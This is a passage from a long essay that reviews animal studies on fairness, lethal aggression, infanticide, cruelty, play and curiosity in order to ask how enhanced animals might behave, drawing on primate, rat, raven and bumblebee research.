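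The macaques also had a control test in which the partner got the same poor food. They rarely refused it, even from a human who had better food on display. This fits inequity aversion better than disappointment in the human, which should have led them to refuse here too. However, the human never reached for the better food in these sessions, so the monkeys may not have expected any. Titchener and colleagues conclude that more than one factor affects refusals.

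People would recognise social disappointment, even though it is not a sense of fairness. They too resent a friend who could easily have helped and did not, regardless of what the friend did for anyone else. In a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology (2017), Engelmann described such expectations of social partners as an important step towards a human-like moral sense. An enhanced chimpanzee with this disposition could hold grudges against people who had kept it in a cage when they could have let it out, without caring how they had treated anyone else.

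### Combining the experiments

Most of these experiments used only a handful of animals. *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals* (Ritov, Völter and colleagues, 2024) therefore pooled the original data from 23 studies, with 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In every study, an animal could do a task for a reward or refuse. The paper counted a refusal whenever the animal did not complete the task or did not take the food.

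They first compared trials in which a partner got better food, or the same food for less effort, with trials in which it did not. The odds of a refusal were about 29% higher when the partner did better, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 3% lower to 72% higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. It was also not significant when they looked only at species in which earlier studies had reported inequity aversion, or only at chimpanzees or capuchins.

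Showing an animal better food than it was going to get had a clearer effect, raising the odds of a refusal by about 67%. When Ritov and colleagues looked only at trials in which the animal had seen better food, they found that whether a partner got it made practically no difference. Animals in these experiments therefore seem to refuse poor food mainly because they have seen something better.

The result is less conclusive for any single species. The analysis included 43 capuchins from five studies. Their odds of refusing when a partner did better could have been anywhere from a quarter lower to more than two and a half times as high, so the analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Ravens are even harder to judge because the only corvid study in the collection, which reported inequity aversion, tested just four ravens and six crows.

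It is also unclear how much an accept-or-reject task can reveal. It can detect that an animal minds getting less only if the animal minds enough to give up food. An animal that minded a little, was hungry, or understood that refusing would change nothing would accept the cucumber and look indifferent. Ritov and colleagues note that human adults and children refuse more in equivalent tests when somebody else gets the better reward, and more than disappointment can explain. So the method can detect inequity aversion in humans, though people may also expect an experimenter to understand their protest.

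Other methods have sometimes given positive results. Ritov and colleagues left out all studies of dogs, because most of these count how many commands a dog obeys before it gives up. In *Inequity aversion in dogs*, a 2018 review, McGetrick and Range argue that disappointment alone cannot explain the dogs' behaviour, because unrewarded dogs worked longer when alone than when a partner was getting rewards.

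*Inequity aversion in social species* (Oberließen, 2019) describes an experiment in which rats could choose between an equal division and one that favoured their partner. The rats showed some preference for the equal division, and this preference was stronger in dominant rats than in subordinates. That pattern would fit concern for rank at least as well as concern for fairness. Wolves and dogs showed no such preference in a touchscreen version, but they probably had not understood the task.

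The reason for a null result matters as much as the result when predicting how enhancement would change an animal. To object to unequal treatment, an animal has to track and compare what it and its partner get, and realise that the experimenter could have treated them alike. Ritov and colleagues suggest that some species may lack the memory or reasoning for this. If so, greater intelligence would provide those abilities, and an enhanced macaque might start objecting to unequal rewards. But chimpanzees seem able to compare alternative possibilities, so Ritov and colleagues think motivation may matter more for them. A more intelligent chimpanzee might understand exactly how much more its partner was getting and still care only about its own share.

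### Six bonobos

Bonobos are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, and they may react differently. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025), Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues tested six bonobos at Leipzig Zoo. In the first experiment, the bonobos exchanged plastic tubes for apple or carrot while a partner got either the same food or a grape. Both kinds of food were in view throughout. Refusals were rare (57 in 1,138 trials) but more common when the partner got the grape.

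Radovanović and colleagues combined these results with data on five bonobos from a 2009 experiment by Juliane Bräuer and others. In the combined data, the odds that a bonobo would complete an exchange were about three times as high when its partner got the same food. The 2009 experiment had counted as evidence against inequity aversion because Bräuer's team analysed the bonobos together with chimpanzees and orangutans, and pooling species can hide an effect that is present in only one of them.

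The combined data still came from only nine bonobos, two of which had taken part in both experiments. The analysis also assumed that inequality affected every bonobo equally, an assumption that Ritov and colleagues had avoided. One or two animals that reacted strongly could therefore have produced much of the result. Radovanović and colleagues checked that the result did not depend on any single pair, but each bonobo belonged to several pairs, so this check does not rule out that possibility.

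In the first experiment, a human handed over the food, so the bonobos could have been disappointed in the human. Radovanović and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, repeating the design that Engelmann's team had used with chimpanzees. The bonobos refused most often when a machine distributed the food and a partner was there to get the better share. They are unlikely to have been disappointed in a machine, so this looks like inequity aversion. But when a human distributed the food, having a partner there to get the better share did not make the bonobos refuse more often. This is odd, because in the first experiment they had refused more often when a human gave their partner something better. Radovanović and colleagues say they have no plausible explanation.

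The three experiments with this design produced quite different patterns:

| Species | When a human distributed the food | When a machine distributed it |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzees (9) | Many refusals, more without a partner | Hardly any refusals |
| Long-tailed macaques (12) | Many refusals, with or without a partner | Hardly any refusals |
| Bonobos (6) | Fewer refusals, and no more with a partner | Most refusals with a partner |

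The machine group included only three bonobos. All three had their sessions with a partner first, because the experimenters had to fix the apparatus and repeat the sessions without a partner. The bonobo result is a reason to test more bonobos, but three animals are too few to give much reason yet to think that the species cares about inequality.

In the first experiment, bonobos also seemed less bothered when a partner was treated better than they were if the two often groomed each other. The statistical model behind this finding was unstable. If the finding holds up, bonobos judge unequal treatment partly by who benefits, as people often do.

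### Playing for raisins

Refusing achieves more in the ultimatum game, because it also costs the other player money. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and the other accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, neither gets anything. Somebody who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people usually offer 40 to 50% and often refuse offers below 20%.

In *Chimpanzees Are Rational Maximizers in an Ultimatum Game*, Jensen, Call and Tomasello (2007) had 11 chimpanzees play a simplified version of the game. The proposer chose between two trays, each with one dish of raisins for itself and one for its partner, and pulled its choice halfway towards the cages. The responder could then pull the tray the rest of the way, so that both could reach their dishes, or leave it, so that neither got anything. One tray always held eight raisins for the proposer and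 two for the responder. Depending on the trial, the other tray held five each, two for the proposer and eight for the responder, eight and two again, or ten for the proposer and none for the responder.

Proposers preferred the selfish tray to the equal one 75% of the time. Responders refused the selfish offer only 5% of the time when the proposer could have chosen an equal split, and 14% of the time when the alternative would have left the responder with nothing. People, by contrast, refuse a selfish offer most often when the proposer could have been fair. The chimpanzees did not seem angry either. They had tantrums or made threatening displays in fewer than 2% of trials, compared with 40% in an earlier experiment where the same animals had food taken from them.

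The responders also accepted more than half of the offers that gave them nothing. They evidently found it hard not to pull, and in separate tests they held back only about 64% of the time when pulling got them no food. Live Science points out that the next round started immediately after an acceptance but a minute after a refusal. A chimpanzee might therefore have accepted an offer it disliked just to get to the next one.

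Proctor, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Chimpanzees play the ultimatum game*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their version, the proposer chose between a token that rewarded both players equally and one that favoured the proposer, and could exchange either token only if its partner cooperated. Chimpanzees and children both tended to choose the equal token, but they preferred the selfish one when the partner had no say.

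Chimpanzees may find it easier to hold back when choosing a token than when reaching for a dish of eight raisins. Jensen and colleagues also based their conclusions mainly on how rarely responders refused a selfish offer, while Proctor and colleagues based theirs mainly on what proposers chose. Chimpanzees may offer an equal share when they think they need to, but accept almost any share themselves. Jensen's proposers also needed their partners' cooperation, but they had little reason to be generous because their partners accepted nearly everything.

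Later experiments support this strategic reading. In *Chimpanzees and bonobos use social leverage in an ultimatum game* (2021), Sánchez-Amaro and Rossano gave some responders another way to get food if they refused an offer. These responders used it to turn down unequal offers, and proposers offered them more. In *Chimpanzees engage in competitive altruism in a triadic ultimatum game* (2024), Sánchez-Amaro, Maurits and Haun had two proposers compete for one responder, which could accept only one offer. The proposers raised their offers over the trials. Self-interest can explain this behaviour without a sense of fairness.

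Biologists think fairness may have evolved through competition for partners, but an individual that is fair only because of this pressure will stop being fair when the pressure ends. Proctor's chimpanzees took the larger share when their partner had no say. A vastly enhanced chimpanzee would rarely need the agreement of ordinary chimpanzees or people, so if it had made equal offers only as a strategy, greater power would make it less fair.

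### Objecting to getting more

Objecting to getting more than a partner is better evidence of a sense of fairness than objecting to getting less, because envy cannot explain it. The evidence that animals do this is poor. Brosnan told CBS News that the capuchin that got the grape did not react at all to the injustice, and she took this as a sign that the monkeys' sense of fairness was still very different from ours.

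*Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game* reports a similar asymmetry after two monkeys had worked together for food. A macaque that got less than its partner was more likely to become aggressive or show signs of stress than one that got the same amount, but a macaque that got more was not. Even the reaction to getting less may only have been disappointment at missing a larger, visible reward.

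Ulber, Hamann and Tomasello (2017) compared chimpanzees directly with young children. The children disliked getting either less or more than a partner, and these reactions depended on a partner being present. The nine chimpanzees tried to get as much food as they could, whether or not a partner was present.

Humans are not consistent about fairness either. Ritov and colleagues note that in every culture researchers have studied, children as young as four will give something up to reject a division that leaves them with less than someone else. According to Radovanović and colleagues, an aversion to getting more usually develops later in childhood and does not appear in all cultures. This suggests upbringing matters a great deal. An enhanced chimpanzee that grew up among people might learn to be embarrassed by a larger share. So far, researchers have found little among chimpanzees that would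 help it develop this response if it grew up only with them.

### Enforcing fairness between others

People also enforce rules of fairness when they have no stake in the outcome. Engelmann and colleagues point out that people will pay to punish somebody who has cheated a stranger. To do this, a person must not only dislike unequal shares but also think that there is a right way to divide things, and that it applies to strangers too.

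Jensen and his colleagues found that chimpanzees punish thieves. But Riedl, Jensen and colleagues later reported, in 2012, that dominant chimpanzees retaliated only when their own food was stolen, and not when a thief robbed another chimpanzee, even a relative. Animals do intervene in one another's quarrels. Ravens, for example, support a companion in a fight. But a raven that does this is being loyal, and it might do the same if its companion had started the fight.

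Apes seem to object to some losses and not to others, even when they are the victims. *Theft in an ultimatum game* (Kaiser, Jensen and colleagues, 2012) tested chimpanzees and bonobos in a version of the game where the proposer could steal from the responder's portion before the responder decided whether to accept what was left. Proposers stole consistently, and responders accepted as long as something remained. Perhaps the responders thought that some food was better than none, which is not unreasonable, but many people in their position would have refused out of anger.

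Human fairness requires this impartiality and some willingness to object to one's own advantage. Without them, an animal that protests against getting less is only looking after itself. A more intelligent chimpanzee could certainly understand a rule against taking another's food and see that its group would be better off if everyone obeyed. It might then enforce the rule because it preferred living in an orderly group. It is much less certain that the chimpanzee would also protect a stranger whose losses did not harm the group, since no chimpanzee did anything similar in the experiments described here.

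## How cruel are social animals, and where does their concern stop?

A chimpanzee that ignores a theft from a stranger may also attack the stranger. Wilson, Boesch and colleagues (2014), in *Lethal aggression in Pan is better explained by adaptive strategies*, combined records from 18 chimpanzee communities that researchers had watched for a total of 426 years. They counted 152 killings in 15 of the communities. Observers saw 58, inferred 41 and suspected 53. Even without the suspected cases, that is about one killing per community every four years.

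Of the 99 victims in the seen and inferred cases, 62 belonged to a different community from their attackers, even though chimpanzees seldom meet their neighbours and could attack members of their own community on any day. At one site, they met neighbours on only 1.9% of the days researchers followed them. Males made up 92% of the attackers. In attacks between communities where observers knew the numbers on both sides, the attackers typically outnumbered the defenders by eight to one. Attackers sometimes took an infant from its mother and left her alive, although they seemed able to kill her too.

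Some anthropologists blame this violence on people, who have cleared forests and fed wild chimpanzees. Wilson and colleagues tested the idea by comparing statistical models of the killing rate. A model with only the number of adult males and the population density had 6.8 times as much support as one based on human disturbance. The most heavily altered site had no killings, and the highest rate came from Ngogo, a fairly undisturbed forest in Uganda. How much density or the number of males matters is less certain, because it changes with the cases included. ProSocial World's *Chimpanzee violence explained* objects that each population has its own history of poaching, habitat loss and crop raiding, which a few general measures could miss.

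Wilson and colleagues conclude that chimpanzees kill rivals when they can do so at little risk to themselves. This is worrying in an enhanced chimpanzee, because with much better weapons than its neighbours it could kill them at little risk almost any day.

### Former companions at Ngogo

The Ngogo chimpanzees killed at least 21 neighbours between 1998 and 2008 and expanded into their territory, according to Live Science's *Chimpanzees in Uganda are locked in a deadly 'civil war'*. Their community grew to about 200, compared with a typical size of 50. In 2015 two clusters within it began to avoid each other, and by 2018 they had become separate groups. UT Austin's *First Clearly Documented Split in World’s Largest Known Chimpanzee Community* (2026) reports 83 chimpanzees in the Western group and 107 in the Central group.

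*Lethal conflict after group fission in wild chimpanzees* (Sandel, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that Western chimpanzees then made 24 attacks over seven years, killing at least seven mature males and 17 infants. Four more deaths in 2025 and early 2026 brought the total to 28, according to Prothom Alo's *Scientists stunned as chimpanzees turn on friends in killing spree* (2026). Mongabay's *Chimp civil war follows rare community split in a Ugandan national park* (2026) gives the Central group's death rate from these attacks as 3,376 per 100,000 a year, against a median of about 100 in other chimpanzee populations. The true rate may be higher, because Smithsonian magazine's *These wild chimps have been fighting in a civil war* notes that another 14 Central chimpanzees disappeared and nobody found their bodies. The Central males killed no Western chimpanzees during the study, although their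 group was larger.

Nobody knows why the community split. Several adult males that may have linked the two clusters died in 2014, a new male took the top rank in 2015, and an epidemic killed 25 chimpanzees in 2017. Sandel and colleagues think changing relationships within a group can be enough to cause collective violence. Michael Wilson, who led the 2014 study, told Mongabay he wondered why the relationships had changed, and suggested competition for food or territory.

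The attacking chimpanzees had groomed, fed and patrolled with their victims for years. *What can a chimpanzee civil war teach us about ourselves?* (Dunn, 2026) includes a 2013 photograph of two male friends, Morton and Garrison. Garrison ended up in the Western group and Morton in the Central one, and in 2024 Western chimpanzees killed Morton. A long friendship with an enhanced chimpanzee might therefore protect a human only while the chimpanzee saw them both as members of the same group.

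If Garrison were cleverer, he might remember his friend and feel the remorse that Darwin predicted, but a good memory could just as easily prolong the feud.

### Killing infants

Infanticide is much more widespread than raiding. Lukas and Huchard, in *The evolution of infanticide by males in mammalian societies*, found reliable records of males killing infants of their own species in 119 of 260 mammal species. The usual explanation is that a nursing mother often cannot conceive, so a male that kills another male's infant can mate with her sooner. Observers have often seen this happen. Consistent with this explanation, infanticide occurs in 76% of the species that do not breed on a yearly cycle, but in only 28% of yearly breeders, whose mothers would usually not conceive before the next season anyway.

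Male infanticide occurs in 66% of mammal species that live in stable groups of both sexes, compared with 40% of solitary species and 18% of species that live in pairs. It is most likely where a few males father most of the young and soon lose their position to rivals. Anyone choosing a mammal to enhance might therefore prefer one that lives in pairs, like the prairie vole, though living in pairs does not rule out infanticide.

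These figures show how many species commit infanticide, but not how often it happens. *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty*, a study of mountain gorillas, compiles the share of infant deaths caused by infanticide in several species: 21% in mountain gorillas, 27% in lions, 60% in geladas (Ethiopian monkeys) and between 31% and 76% in chacma baboons.

Females kill infants too. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a later survey by Lukas and Huchard that found females doing this in 89 of 289 mammal species, probably to protect resources for their own young. Female prairie dogs commonly kill the young of lower-ranking neighbours, even those of close relatives, according to *Social competition and selection in males and females*. The review *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion* mentions a killer whale that helped her adult son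 kill an unrelated infant, perhaps because of her attachment to him.

A male lion's motive for killing cubs is presumably simple, such as hostility to unfamiliar cubs, and he might still feel it after enhancement. Intelligence could also remove a protection that infants now have. Lukas and Huchard found that infanticide tends to disappear in lineages where females mate with many males, apparently because no male can tell which young are his. A male with a human-level mind could use genetic testing to find out.

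### Sexual coercion

Male chimpanzees use aggression to get matings. In a 2014 paper, Joseph Feldblum and his colleagues analysed 17 years of behavioural and genetic records from Gombe, in Tanzania. High-ranking males were more likely to father a female's offspring if they were more aggressive towards her when she was not sexually receptive. Aggression while she was receptive was associated with more matings but did not predict fatherhood. This suggests that long-term intimidation works better than force at the moment of mating. The evidence is a correlation, though the researchers allowed for other influences such as rank.

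A more intelligent male could intimidate females in this way far more effectively, since he would understand what frightened a female and could follow her anywhere. Whether he would want to do so depends on why males attack now, and we can't tell from the records whether a male attacks a female to make her comply later or simply has a short temper around females.

### Are bonobos gentler?

Bonobos have a reputation for peace, and chimpanzees for war. Mouginot, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in expression of male aggression between wild bonobos and chimpanzees*, checked this by following one male at a time and recording every aggressive act that involved him. They compared 12 male bonobos at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, with 14 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Aggressive acts were 2.8 times as frequent among the bonobos, and acts with physical contact were 3.0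 times as frequent. Dividing their counts by the hours of observation gives these rates:

| Aggressive acts per 100 hours | Bonobos | Chimpanzees |
|---|---|---|
| By the followed male against males | 8.6 | 2.7 |
| By the followed male against females | 0.8 | 2.9 |
| By females against the followed male | 4.0 | 0.2 |

Male bonobos mostly fight other males, and they usually fight alone. Among the animals followed, allies took part in 1% of bonobos' attacks and 13.2% of chimpanzees' attacks. Mouginot and colleagues suspect that male chimpanzees attack less often because one that starts a fight may face several opponents. In both species, males that made more physical attacks also mated more.

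Other comparisons give different results. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently*, found no difference between the species in overall or contact aggression across 22 zoo groups, but large differences between groups of the same species. According to *The Bonobo Myth*, Shibata and Furuichi (2024), in *Comparative analysis of intragroup intermale relationships*, found more contact aggression among wild male chimpanzees than among wild male bonobos at another pair of sites. How often bonobos quarrel therefore seems to depend a good deal on which groups are studied.

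Bonobos do seem to kill each other less often than chimpanzees do on average. The 2014 survey also covered four bonobo communities over a total of 92 years. At the chimpanzees' average rate, researchers would have seen or inferred about 21 killings in that time, but they had only one suspected case. Western chimpanzees also kill much less than eastern ones, and their rate did not differ significantly from the bonobos'. KSL's *Are bonobos truly the peaceful counterparts to chimps?* mentions a 2025 report of bonobos killing a member of their own group, and *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes a case between groups. Given these cases, the anthropologist Brian Hare's summary for The New York Times (2024), "Chimpanzees murder, and bonobos don't", is now too strong.

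One reason male bonobos are restrained towards females may be that the females form coalitions against them. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* (Fruth, Gort and colleagues, 2025) reports that females directed 85% of their coalitions against males, and ranked higher where they formed coalitions more often. An enhanced male that no longer feared the females might therefore behave much worse.

Bonobo groups also meet peacefully, sometimes for days. In *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (2023), Liran Samuni and Martin Surbeck reported that members of different groups at Kokolopori groomed one another, shared food and supported one another in disputes. They helped non-relatives as well as relatives, even when they got nothing back immediately. The bonobos that cooperated most within their own group were also the most inclined to cooperate outside it. This is the best evidence from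 wild apes that attachment to one's own group need not involve hostility to others. However, these outsiders were neighbours that the bonobos met repeatedly.

### Strangers and other species

Jingzhi Tan and Brian Hare tested bonobos with real strangers in *Bonobos Share with Strangers* (2013). A sanctuary bonobo in a room with food could open a door to let in another bonobo, which would then eat some of the food. The bonobos often opened the door, and they preferred to let in a stranger over a group-mate. They may have wanted company more than they wanted the stranger to eat. In another experiment, they helped a stranger reach food even though the two could not get together afterwards. But they did not hand over food they already had when there was no prospect of contact.

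A bonobo's interest in strangers therefore seems partly curiosity and partly a willingness to do favours that require little sacrifice. That willingness is unreliable, since the adult bonobos Verspeek and colleagues tested did not feed even their own group-mates.

The evidence that animals care about other species is mostly anecdotal. In 1996 a small boy fell into the gorilla enclosure at Brookfield Zoo near Chicago, and a female called Binti Jua picked him up and carried him to a door where staff could reach him. Keepers had earlier used a doll to teach her how to care for an infant, so she may have been treating the boy as she had learned to treat the doll. Humpback whales sometimes drive killer whales away from seals. In 2017 Robert Pitman and his colleagues reviewed 115 encounters between humpbacks and killer whales, and thought that the humpbacks probably responded to the sound of an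 attack before they knew what the victim was. A habit of protecting humpback calves could therefore lead them to rescue seals by accident.

People remember and retell rescues, but nobody counts the times a gorilla ignored an injured animal or a humpback swam past, so even a true story is weak evidence of how an animal generally treats other species. The chimpanzees that climbed to fetch a stick for a person they hardly knew are much better evidence. But they had grown up around people, and wild chimpanzees hunt monkeys and may start eating them alive.

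### Indifference and cruelty

A chimpanzee eating a live monkey may be indifferent to its suffering, meaning that the monkey's pain has no influence on what the chimpanzee does. An animal may also use violence as a means, for example to get territory or a mate. Cruelty in the strict sense requires wanting another's suffering for its own sake. These differences affect what an animal would do with greater intelligence and wealth. An animal that hurts others only to get food could stop when it has plenty. An indifferent one might do enormous harm as a side effect of pursuing other goals. A cruel one would look for victims even when it had everything else it wanted.

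Observers can rarely tell from field records which of these is at work. Wilson and colleagues explain how killing might benefit chimpanzees, but not what a Western male at Ngogo feels as he beats a former companion. John Mitani, who has studied Ngogo since 1995, told Prothom Alo that the attackers "beat and jump on the victim relentlessly". They may hate the victim, fear it, or be caught up in the excitement of the group.

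Fighting can be rewarding. In laboratory experiments, male mice learn to perform a task for the chance to attack a weaker male. But a mouse may like winning without caring whether the loser is in pain. Natacha Mendes, Nikolaus Steinbeis and their colleagues came closer to testing the desire to see suffering in a chimpanzee experiment published in 2018. One person gave the chimpanzees food and another took it away. A third then pretended to hit one of these two people with a stick while moving out of sight. The chimpanzees had to push open a heavy door to keep watching, and they did so more often when the person being hit had taken their food.

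They may have enjoyed the punishment, or just wanted to know what happened to somebody who mattered to them. Either way, they were less eager to watch the generous person suffer, which suggests vindictiveness rather than a general taste for watching others suffer. There is very little evidence that any animal enjoys the suffering of a harmless victim, perhaps partly because such enjoyment requires some understanding of what the victim feels. Enhancement would supply that understanding, which could make an animal crueller as well as kinder.

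How often an animal quarrels is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, compared 100 group-living primate species, including humans. Adults killed adults of other groups in 22% of them, and infanticide occurred in 65%. Species with one kind of killing were more likely to have the other kinds, but frequent minor aggression was only weakly related to killing. A bonobo that often quarrels could therefore be safer to enhance than a chimpanzee that seldom fights.

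### The human record

A test that excluded every violent species would exclude humans. The United Nations estimated the world's homicide rate in 2021 at just under six per 100,000 people, far below the chimpanzee median of about 100. But homicide figures leave out most deaths in war, and human violence comes in much larger bursts. In 1994 Rwandans killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days, most of them Tutsi. That was around 7% of the population, about twice the share that Ngogo's Central group lost in a full year. Many of the killers knew their victims, as the Western chimpanzees did.

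Frans de Waal, quoted by Weiler (2014) in *Tribal violence comes naturally to chimpanzees*, stresses that most people, most of the time, live in peace with their neighbours, marry them and trade with them. Humans also sometimes condemn massacres that their own side commits, and they send money to strangers they will never meet. No chimpanzee is known to do anything like this. According to *Natural born killers* (2014), a University of Michigan release about the 2014 survey, humans can change their own behaviour in ways that chimpanzees cannot. An enhanced chimpanzee presumably could as well, if it wanted to.

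Human concern for other species has grown more slowly. People kill about 80 billion land animals a year for food, many of them after short lives in crowded sheds, though few of the people who eat them want them to suffer. An enhanced chimpanzee could be loyal to its friends, at peace with neighbouring chimpanzees and free of cruelty in the strict sense, and still treat humans much as humans treat farm animals.

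## Do animals value play, discovery and beauty?

Suppose the members of a society of enhanced animals ate, slept and bred in peace, but never played a game, wondered what lay behind a hill or made anything for the pleasure of looking at it. Many people would see little worth wanting in such a society, even though it harmed nobody. It therefore matters whether living animals already enjoy play, discovery or beauty.

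### What counts as play

People recognise that a kitten pouncing on a ball of wool is playing largely by imagining themselves in its place, which is harder to do with a turtle or a bee. *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain* (Burghardt, 2010) therefore sets out five criteria, all of which a behaviour must meet to count as play. The behaviour is not fully functional in the context where it occurs, so it does little for the animal's survival at the time. The animal does it voluntarily, or because doing it is rewarding in itself. It differs from the serious version of the behaviour; for example, the animal may exaggerate it or leave out the last step. The animal repeats it, but not in the rigid way that a caged bear paces. The animal starts when it is well fed, healthy and not under great stress, though mild boredom may encourage it.

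By Burghardt's five criteria, a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington was playing when she shook old shoes as a dog would and had tugs-of-war with her favourite keeper. Burghardt also counts many human activities as play, from gourmet cooking to doodling. The criteria do not strictly require pleasure, because it is so hard to detect in a turtle or a fish, so an animal could meet all five without enjoying itself.

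### Rats, ravens and bumblebees

In 2019 Annika Reinhold, Michael Brecht and their colleagues in Berlin reported teaching rats to play hide-and-seek with a person. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Scientists taught these adorable rats to play hide and seek* (2019), six young males learned to seek, and five of them also learned to hide. Each round began with the rat in a small box in the middle of a large room. The rat had to seek if the experimenter hid and then opened the box by remote control, and to hide if the experimenter crouched beside the open box. Every round ended with petting, tickling or rough play, never food.

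Tickling is a reward too, so the rats might have hidden only to get tickled. Gizmodo quotes the researchers' reasons for doubting this. Hiding rats usually kept quiet when the experimenter found them, and they often ran off and hid again, which delayed the tickling. They also seemed tired after 20 rounds, whereas rats that work for food will carry on for hundreds. The researchers thought this evidence favoured play for its own sake "tentatively, but not conclusively".

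Jennifer Vonk, a psychologist who was not involved in the study, suggested to Gizmodo that the rats may also just have liked shelter. But they preferred opaque boxes to transparent ones only when hiding, not when seeking, according to a passage from the original paper quoted in *The neurobiology of play*. The rats also seem to have kept track of which role they had. *Unsupervised discovery of behaviorally relevant brain states in rats playing hide-and-seek* (Bagi, Brecht and Sanguinetti-Scheck, 2022) analysed recordings from four rats and found that some patterns of activity in the front of the brain were more common in one role than in the other. Vonk wanted to know whether the rats would play the same way with a doll, or with one another. Until somebody tries this, it is unclear how much of the game depends on having a living opponent.

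Ravens and kea play without training, and Burghardt considers their play much more complex than that of most mammals. Wenig and colleagues tested whether play spreads among ten young ravens. They gave one or more birds a wooden board with movable tubes and ten coloured objects, while the others watched through wire mesh. The watchers became more likely to jump about, hang from perches and play with one another, as if they had caught a playful mood. They did not handle objects any more than before, which they would have done if they were copying. The amounts were tiny, though, with social play among the watchers rising from less than a hundredth of a second per minute to about an eighth of a second. Some of the jumping may have been frustration at seeing others with toys, but that does not explain the play between companions well.

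In *Positive emotional contagion in a New Zealand parrot*, Schwing, Nelson and colleagues (2017) report that both young and adult wild kea played more when they heard recordings of the kea's play call. Recordings of chimpanzee laughter had no comparable effect on chimpanzees, according to *Laughter, play faces and mimicry in animals*.

In *Do bumble bees play?*, Galpayage Dona, Solvi and colleagues (2022) let 45 bumblebees walk from their nest to a feeding area along a clear path. Nine small wooden balls that could roll lay on one side of the path, and nine balls stuck to the floor lay on the other. Over 18 days, for three hours a day, the bees left the path and rolled balls 910 times. One bee did it 117 times. Before their first roll, the bees entered the two areas about equally often, but afterwards they entered the area with loose balls 1,467 times and the area with fixed balls 952 times.

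The researchers considered several explanations other than play. The balls never provided food, and no bee extended its tongue towards one. Females rolled balls most in their first week, whereas their foraging increased with age. The bees rolled balls in all directions, including towards the path, so they were not clearing the way. Males tried to mate with females 16 times but never with a ball.

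In another experiment, 42 bees passed through a chamber that was sometimes yellow and sometimes blue, and it contained balls only when it was one of those colours. When the bees later chose between the two colours with no balls present, they tended to choose the one they associated with balls. The chamber had always been empty when it was the other colour, so the bees may have liked having objects around more than rolling them, though their preference for loose balls over fixed ones suggests otherwise. Burghardt told National Geographic that this was one of the "best experiments" on animal play.

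All three cases meet the criteria reasonably well, with different weak points:

| Criterion | Rats | Ravens | Bumblebees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not fully useful at the time | Hid from a person who was no threat | Hung from perches, flew to and fro | Got no food, mates or shelter |
| Voluntary or rewarding | Hid again when found, but learned the game for tickling | Played without any reward | Left a clear path to reach the balls |
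| Unlike the serious version | Sought out the person they hid from | Lay on their sides to hold objects | Did not feed, sting or mate |
| Repeated but varied | Changed hiding places | Varied their play; researchers excluded rigid pecking | Rolled for anything from 0.4 to 31 seconds |
| Relaxed | Knew the experimenters well | Never went without food | Had constant food, but perhaps little else to do |

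Galpayage Dona and colleagues suggest that bees find rolling balls pleasant. Their evidence shows that something about the balls draws bees back, but a bee could return without feeling anything. The case for enjoyment is stronger in rats, which leap about and call while playing and, in other experiments, make high-pitched "giggles" when tickled.

Brecht suggests in NeuroCure's *Rats play hide and seek* that the game lets rats practise a behaviour that mattered in their evolution. Hiding from predators is an obvious candidate. But as with helping, the evolutionary function need not be the rats' motive, and an enhanced rat with no predators might like the game just as much.

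### Curiosity without a reward

An enhanced animal would almost certainly investigate the world, but this alone would not show that it valued discovery, because knowledge helps with nearly any goal. A curious mind wants some answers even when it has no use for them. A mind that wanted only to make paperclips would still study physics, but it would lose interest in any question whose answer could not lead to more paperclips.

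When exploring leads to food, it is hard to tell whether an animal values discovery or has learned that exploring brings food. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* describes a test in which rats could inspect two areas before searching for food. A cue to the food's location would remain during the search in one area but be gone in the other, so a rat that planned ahead should have inspected the temporary cue more closely. The rats did not. When they had only the task with the temporary cue, they inspected it more as the sessions went on, but by then inspecting it had often led to food, so they may have been repeating a rewarded behaviour.

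In an experiment published in 1953, the psychologist Robert Butler rewarded rhesus monkeys only with a view, instead of food. He shut them, one at a time, in a box with two small doors, each marked with a different colour. If a monkey pushed the door with the correct colour, it could look out at the laboratory for half a minute. The monkeys learned which colour to choose and kept choosing it day after day. In later tests, they worked harder to see another monkey or a moving toy train than to see an empty room.

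Hunger cannot explain why the monkeys looked out, and what they saw was of no practical use to them. But a monkey alone in a dull box may look out because it is lonely or wants to check for danger, rather than because it is curious. Their interest in the toy train is the best evidence of curiosity, since the train was neither company nor food, though its movement might have alarmed them. A stricter test would be whether monkeys that had companions and were free to leave still went out of their way to look at something new.

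Changes in interest over time can also help to distinguish motives. An animal that explores because it is hungry should stop when it is full, and one that explores out of curiosity should stop once the object is familiar. Play tends to follow a third pattern, as with the bees, which rolled more balls over their first few days and then fewer. Galpayage Dona and colleagues take this as a sign of play, since exploration should have declined quickly.

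Some animals also work for food when the same food is freely available, which is called contrafreeloading. One idea is that they treat the work as a kind of game, much as a person might enjoy growing tomatoes they could easily buy. *Contrafreeloading in kea (Nestor notabilis) in comparison to Grey parrots (Psittacus erithacus)* notes that grey parrots, which play with objects comparatively little, contrafreeload only sometimes, and that this varies a lot between individuals and tasks.

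### Blue feathers

The bowerbirds of Australia and New Guinea support Darwin's remark that animals "admire widely-different objects". A male satin bowerbird builds a bower of two parallel walls of upright sticks on the ground, paints the walls with chewed plants and sets out blue objects nearby, such as parrot feathers, flowers and bottle tops. Females visit several bowers, watch the males display and choose a mate, then nest elsewhere and raise the young alone. In the 1980s the biologist Gerald Borgia removed the decorations from some bowers, and the males that had built them mated less often than males that kept their decorations.

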